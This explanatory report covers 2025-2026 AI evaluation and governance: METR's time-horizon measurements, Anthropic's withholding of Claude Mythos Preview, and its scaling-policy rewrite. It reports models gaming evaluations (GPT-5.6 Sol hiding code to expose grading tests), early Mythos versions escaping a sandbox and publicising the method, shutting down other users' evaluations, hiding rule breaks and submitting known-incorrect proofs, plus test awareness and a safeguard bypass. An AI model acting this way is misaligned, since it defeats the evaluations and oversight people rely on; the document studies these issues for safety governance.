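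METR and Anthropic disagreed again about where a threshold lay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Partial automation, which METR had raised as an objection in the spring, was now the main subject of its work with Anthropic.

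### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI brought in METR before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, in the summer of 2026. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the measure it had used for GPT-5.4. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The model often finishes such tasks several times faster than a human.

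METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

A simple curve of this kind is p = h / (h + t), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% chance on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. METR's fitted curves can be steeper or flatter than this one.

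Sol was difficult to assess because it cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It then had to decide how to interpret the runs with cheating when judging Sol's ability.

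The same behaviour can give different horizons, depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a human 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. If the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate is 30%, and the simple curve gives a horizon of about 7 hours. If the tester counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 37 hours. If the tester discards them, three of the remaining six runs are successes and the horizon is 16 hours.

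METR did this with its real data and got results that were even further apart:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

These tasks would take a person working 40 hours a week about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

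Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

The standard method is reasonable for comparing models, since it counts only honest work. But it is the least cautious of the three methods for ruling out a dangerous ability, because the tester needs to know how high that ability might plausibly be and the standard method gives the lowest figure.

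METR had warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Two of the three estimates are far above that limit, and the interval for the third extends well beyond it. So a model that never cheated might also have been difficult to measure.

Counting cheating as success multiplied the estimate for Sol by at least 24. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, in November 2025, the same choice raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions.

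The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR thought its own prompts and task instructions might have affected the rate. In separate cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### What METR concluded about Sol

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

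This judgement is plausible, but both kinds of evidence have limits. A long-term trend is useful for predicting an ordinary model but much less useful for spotting an exceptional one, and spotting exceptional models is one of the main reasons to test. The other scores could have revealed a sudden jump, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

METR's judgement also covered less than OpenAI's. METR's stated conclusion was about the Critical threshold for self-improvement, while OpenAI decided that Sol had not reached even the lower High threshold. OpenAI had its own self-improvement tests. Several were new, because one old test was becoming saturated and another included problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. In one new test, models tried to fix real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. Sol did better than earlier models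 but solved only some of them.

METR found some reassurance in Sol's cheating because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR reasoned that a company able to catch this would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It said it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

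The argument depends on how much OpenAI monitored its internal deployments. In late June, METR listed "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" among the company's good practices. Less than a month later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, after which it acknowledged gaps in that monitoring. METR's inference could still hold for the runs that OpenAI did monitor, but it gives little reassurance about the others.

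OpenAI's rights over the report resembled Anthropic's veto. Its communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Because METR had set its own measurements aside and relied partly on what OpenAI told it, OpenAI may have been able to block an important part of METR's argument. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

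### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

A year earlier, METR had found a more orderly way to use a developer's private knowledge. When it tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought GPT-5 probably could not sabotage AI development, or survive and copy itself outside human control. These conclusions would be wrong if the model had hidden its abilities, or if OpenAI had a much better way of getting results from it. METR could not settle either point by running more of the same tests.

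It therefore wrote down the assumptions its judgement depended on and asked OpenAI about each one. METR called this an assurance checklist. The system card for GPT-5, in which OpenAI summarises the exchange, gives these examples:

| What METR needed to assume | Examples of what OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
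| The model's ability to underperform deliberately or sabotage research was not a large jump over existing models | The measured abilities fitted the increase in computing power, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the results, and of no tools that would drastically improve performance |

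METR said the information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also used an automated monitor to check GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming, but people who read some of the reasoning found that it sometimes recognised it was being tested.

The checklist and the Opus 4.6 survey both drew on what people inside a company knew. Anthropic asked its staff to predict what a model could become in three months, whereas most of METR's questions were about what OpenAI had done or already knew. OpenAI's researchers were in a much better position to answer questions of that kind, and false answers to them are also easier to expose later. Some of the assertions were still judgements, such as the one about having no particular reason to expect a problem.

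METR had to trust OpenAI's statements, which is an obvious weakness. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which used a longer version of the checklist, METR said it had not independently verified the statements and was assuming they were true. Theft of the model and misuse inside the company were also possible before METR had access to GPT-5, so if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed. To allow for this, METR also judged whether its conclusions would hold for a somewhat more capable successor.

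### What would have changed their minds

In both the Opus 4.6 and Sol cases, it is hard to tell what evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion. This was already a common gap in developers' reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. STREAM's criteria include saying what results would have falsified the developer's conclusions and describing any notable disagreement over what the results meant.

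None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion. The comparison covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge and depends on the judgement of three people, who discussed their differences and occasionally voted to settle them. The reports also came out before the standard. Still, Reed and colleagues had chosen companies that were already among the most open about such tests, so other developers were probably not doing better.

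Anthropic already published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted companies to explain how the results, taken together, would lead to a different conclusion. They didn't ask companies to bind themselves to a fixed rule. A developer could publish a set of results that would suggest higher risk, and later explain why it had changed its interpretation.

Opus 4.6 scored above Anthropic's threshold of 0.6 on one set of tests, but this did not change Anthropic's conclusion. Five of the 16 staff gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic kept its conclusion after following up. It may have been right both times, but a reader cannot tell how high the score would have had to be, or how many staff would have had to stand by their answers, to change the conclusion.

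The problem is likely to grow as the tests fall further behind the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

METR had come closer to stating its conditions when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected how long a time horizon OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months, and the upper limit was below 20 hours. METR said it thought even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk it was studying. Its safety argument did not cover longer horizons, though a longer horizon would not have proved that a model was dangerous. For Sol, only the estimate that counted cheating as failure was below 20 hours.

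## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld although the written policy allowed release

Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, which Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not cover. Anthropic therefore had strong evidence that the model was dangerous but no threshold that applied to it. With Claude Opus 4.6, two months earlier, the problem had been the lack of a good test for an existing threshold. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The people in charge at Anthropic withheld the model because they doubted it was safe, even though it had passed under the written policy.

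### What the policy covered

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force that day had taken effect five days earlier. It was a small update to a February rewrite, which had replaced fixed triggers with an overall judgement of risk. It listed four thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; strong safeguards applied |
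| Significantly helping expert-backed teams to make new and far deadlier ones | Not crossed |
| Having the opportunity to carry out high-stakes sabotage | Relevant to this model; risk very low, but higher than before |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

None of these findings ruled out a general release. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and said the risk from new kinds of weapon would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The policy required Anthropic to explain how a much more capable model changed its risk assessment, but not to withhold the model.

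Hacking was missing partly because the February rewrite had dropped it. The policy also defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and banks could do enormous damage without meeting that definition.

Anthropic did treat hacking as a serious risk in other documents. A separate framework, published to comply with Californian law, covered cyber offence and set a lower bar for catastrophe, which included more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for regulation, lists cyber risk among four catastrophic risks that the law should address. But Anthropic explained its decision to withhold Mythos Preview by citing what the model could do, not a rule in any of these documents.

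The decision didn't break the scaling policy either. An appendix says the policy's commitments do not prevent Anthropic from taking extra precautions, such as not deploying a model.

### What the testers saw, and who got access

Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on nearly all of Anthropic's usual hacking tests. On one public set, it solved all 35 challenges in each of ten attempts. Anthropic therefore relied more on trials with real software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million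 times without detecting the flaw.

Attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic turned the task into a test that gave a model a collection of Firefox crashes and 250 attempts to take control of the program. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a success would not have been enough to break into an ordinary user's computer.

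Outside testers also found limits to what Mythos Preview could do. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed in a simulation of an industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). There was good evidence that it could find flaws on a huge scale and attack poorly defended networks, but not that it could break into any target.

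Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws in their own software, but a general release would have given attackers the model at the same time. Willison (2026), writing on the day of the announcement, described the aim of withholding it as giving the software industry time to prepare.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, on terms that limited the model to cybersecurity work. Its main safeguard was choosing who could use the model. It also monitored the partners' use, but did not block dangerous requests, because defenders needed to make them.

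### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

The system card contains a second apparent contradiction. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on "essentially every dimension we can measure", but also thought it probably posed the greatest misalignment risk of any model it had released.

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains more formally that the risk depends on how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Alignment tests mostly address the likelihood of an attempt. A more capable model is more likely to succeed, can do more damage when it does, and gets harder work with less supervision.

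Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. Staff give it a million tasks, and each incident costs $1,000 to fix, so its ten incidents cost $10,000 in total. Its successor goes wrong half as often per task, but staff trust it with four times as many tasks, and each incident costs five times as much to fix. The successor causes 20 incidents, which cost $100,000 in total, ten times as much as the older model's.

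The real incidents fit this pattern. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When asked to stop one evaluation, another early version shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them before it changed the training, and saw no clear cover-ups by the final version.

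The good alignment scores may also overstate how well the model usually behaves, because it may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. From the model's internal workings, Anthropic estimated that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough, given its other evidence, for the results to remain useful.

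The two judgements are therefore compatible, but a release rule based only on the first would have been unsafe. If Anthropic had required only that each new model behave better than the last, Mythos Preview would have passed easily.

### A 24-hour review before staff could use it

Anthropic's staff could normally use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview was improving so quickly that Anthropic added a 24-hour step, during which it kept the model out of tools that could act on the company's systems and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen checks. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the files that would let someone else run it) and replayed a week of real coding requests. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation.

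The reviewers found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it refused to steal its own weights even under pressure. But they noticed that it sometimes made up steps in its work or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. They recommended going ahead with wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only afterwards, by monitoring staff use. Anthropic explained that its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, that the model faced less varied work because the group was small, and that the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

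Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a one-day review. Anthropic later found that the model broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were one in 100,000, a team that checked 10,000 transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one example, and it would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A review like this can catch a model that misbehaves often, but monitoring afterwards matters more for rare failures. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests.

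Outsiders first read about this 42 days after internal use began. The scaling policy gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model that posed significant new risks. But the 30 days began when Anthropic decided that a model posed such risks, not when staff began to use it, so the 42 days do not by themselves show a breach.

### Relying on judgement

In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that its views of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". The clearest example is its conclusion about automated research. Mythos Preview scored 0.65 on internal tests, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6, which Opus 4.6 had already passed. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked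 to the participants, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not follow up. This avoided another round of one-sided corrections, but it meant that Anthropic discounted answers it had not checked.

The policy also counted the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities were improving at twice the rate expected without AI's help, and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic measured its models' rate of improvement in the period leading up to Mythos Preview at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods.

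Whether the model had crossed the threshold then depended on what had caused the gains. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the gains came from human discoveries made without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, since research also needs computing power.

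The most important factor was the opinion of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Based on conversations with staff and observation of their work, the officer did not think the model was close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic published some of the model's mistakes to illustrate this. In one, the model reran identical code to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result. These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic picked them to support a conclusion it had already reached.

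Anthropic's judgement was stricter on hacking than its policy required, but more lenient on biology than the policy's literal wording. The threshold for new biological weapons referred to "significantly" helping expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. It decided that the threshold was meant to describe a much larger jump, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the wording. That interpretation is sensible, and experts did find the model weak at planning new research, but it meant that the people applying the rule were also deciding what it meant.

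Because the public could not try the model, Anthropic also added a section called "Impressions", in which staff described its character and what it was like to use. They found it opinionated, funny and less inclined to flatter than earlier models, with an odd tendency to end conversations too soon. Some observations were relevant to safety. Engineers found its mistakes subtler and slower to check, and thought it still could not manage live systems unsupervised.

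Anthropic told readers to treat these impressions as illustrations, not as evidence for or against the formal tests. This was reasonable because many were anecdotes, and one quotation turned out to be from Opus 4.6, an error Anthropic corrected the next day. But the GPT-4o testers' unease was also only an impression, and a remark that mistakes are getting harder to spot deserves a follow-up test even if it proves nothing alone.

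### A gap filled, or a policy that failed

On a favourable reading, Anthropic's leaders noticed a danger their policy had overlooked and acted on it at some commercial cost. No list of thresholds will cover everything, and the policy deliberately left room for extra caution. Under the restricted release, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Finding a flaw does not fix it, however, and nobody can know how many attacks a general release would have caused.

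The unfavourable reading is that the policy would have allowed Anthropic to sell an exceptional hacking tool to anyone. The policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on deployment and on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they had been more optimistic, or under more pressure from a competitor, no threshold in the policy would have stopped a release because of the model's hacking ability. They could also have later reversed the decision to withhold the model without showing that any particular condition had been met.

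Both readings are right. The evidence suggests that Anthropic made a good decision in April, but the policy would not have protected the public from a bad one, at least for hacking. A written threshold would have given outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to, although the company would still have needed judgement to decide whether the model had reached it.

### The public version and the government's intervention

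In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5's filters passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad, so they also caught many harmless requests.

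Fable 5 at first gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user. This restriction caused particular anger, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic then changed it so that users would know when it applied.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

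Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disagreed that a narrow bypass justified recalling the model. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the attack code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. This evidence comes from the company whose product was off the market, but outsiders have no equivalent account from the government, whose letter gave no details of its concern.

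Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

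In April, Anthropic used its own judgement, rather than a written threshold, to hold back a model. In June, when the government did something similar to Anthropic, the company wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company restricting its own product is different from a government restricting it, but people tend to value written criteria more when someone else is making the judgement. Anthropic and several partners then began drafting a common scale for bypasses, which would score how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

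Anthropic continued to separate its public and restricted models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a small set of vetted organisations. In October the company opened a three-level access programme to which security professionals could apply. It also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

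Companies also acted before they had proof in 2025, but in those cases a threshold existed and it was unclear whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and similar weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. That was a large improvement, but someone with a written plan would still have much to do before they had a working weapon.

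The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force covered unclear results like this one. It allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed a threshold. Staff still had to judge what distance was sufficient.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a virtual computer. It treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still launched the product, with added monitoring and other safeguards.

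These precautions had fairly small drawbacks. Both products still went on general sale, and the main drawbacks were probably the extra computing power the filters used and the legitimate biology questions they blocked. When Anthropic tested an early version of its filters on another model, the filters blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Withholding Mythos Preview was far more disruptive, because nearly all of Anthropic's customers had to do without it. It makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before taking a more disruptive precaution, and for Mythos Preview Anthropic could point to thousands of real software flaws.

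If Anthropic had waited for proof in 2025, it could have waited a long time. Nearly a year after Opus 4, it still found it hard to be confident whether the far more capable Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

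## Anthropic's scaling policy: from fixed triggers to an overall risk judgement

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview under a policy it had rewritten six weeks earlier. Before February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy used fixed triggers. Once a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place or stop. Version 3.0 kept thresholds but weakened the consequences of crossing them and gave more weight to the company's overall judgement of the risk.

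### How the fixed triggers worked

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level and the company did not have the matching safeguards.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. That month it published a report on how it was meeting the level's deployment standard, which is meant to prevent misuse, and its security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model. The main protection against misuse was classifiers, separate AI filters that block exchanges about making biological and similar weapons.

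The promise to pause always had exceptions. Williams and Freund found that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

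Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). From October 2024, it had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore already took judgement 16 months before Version 3.0, though the consequences of crossing one were still fixed.

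| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tied levels of ability to safeguards, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a reasoned case |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the automated-research threshold in two; added one for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 security had to cover |
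| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the automated-research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let an independent trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |

Version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026.

### What version 3.0 changed

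For each threshold, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. At the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing it. Meeting that standard would probably require security that can resist thieves working for a state, which Anthropic does not commit to providing alone.

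A few narrower commitments to delay remained. If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay if it loses its lead.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable, and it grades its own progress toward them. The Risk Reports cover all its public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic has to discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

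### Who decides, and where objections go

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to criticise it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

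The board and the Trust therefore usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it partly controls when the requirement applies. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though the review may be private. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers say where they disagree and whether any redactions affect their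 disagreements. They can publish anything that isn't confidential.

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate, document the report and its findings, and update the board every quarter. But an employee who thinks a risk rating is too low has no breach to report, so that criticism belongs in the internal feedback, which the board and the Trust receive but Anthropic doesn't have to answer or publish. The policy requires a much fuller record of an alleged breach than of a disagreement about risk, even though such disagreements matter more when the company relies on judgement.

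Some of these arrangements changed between February and July. The Trust gained real powers, while internal critics lost a little influence. Version 3.0 called for feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to solicit internal feedback. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest get a copy with minimal redactions.

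About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The check is not meant to assess whether the company's decisions were good.

### The case for the change

Anthropic's main public argument was that one company cannot control the overall risk from AI. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and argued that the highest security standards were not yet possible.

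Supporters of the rewrite also objected to how fixed triggers worked inside the company. Nobody could say exactly when a model had crossed a threshold, though much depended on it. Staff had a reason to argue that a model was below the threshold, and security work increasingly focused on the few measures that counted for compliance, when broader protection might have reduced the risk more.

Anthropic's own earlier account supports the complaint about ambiguity. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the old threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold concerned whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, which was the question behind the Opus 4.6 staff survey.

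The replacement is not much easier to apply, however. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused a doubling in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, making training nine times as effective. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). Deciding how much of such a gain came from AI still takes judgement, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about it over the summer, though a wrong answer has less serious consequences for the company under version 3.0.

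There is less evidence that compliance distorted Anthropic's work. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and said the extra time had improved them. This is a fair but minor example of a deadline conflicting with quality. But some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, and more flexible rules would not have fixed that.

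Fixed triggers also pushed Anthropic to do useful work. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic counts this pressure among the old policy's successes and hopes the roadmap will have the same effect. One roadmap goal was to build an internal method that could find ways past the weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates its completion to 6 October, nearly three months early. This early result is encouraging, but Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought it could reach and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

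On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic was evidently willing to hold back releases, which weakens the claim that competition prevents a developer from slowing down. However, the old commitment also covered development, and it is too early to know how far the company will fall behind its competitors.

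### The case for keeping the triggers

A commitment is most useful when the people who made it no longer want to keep it. By the time a model is ready, a company has spent heavily on it, customers are waiting and competitors are close behind. Its staff may sincerely come to believe that the threshold was badly worded or that this model is an exception. A fixed trigger protects against that reasoning because the company settled the question before it had a product at stake.

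Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wants companies to honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one. But the evidence for relaxing a rule should, in Mowshowitz's view, have to be much stronger than it is now, especially when a company does so because a model is about to cross the threshold.

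Williams and Freund add that a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it admitted unacceptable risk and then justified going ahead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another commentary, notes with concern that the reports are not timed to model releases. A system card accompanies each release, but an overall assessment published months after a launch comes too late to stop it.

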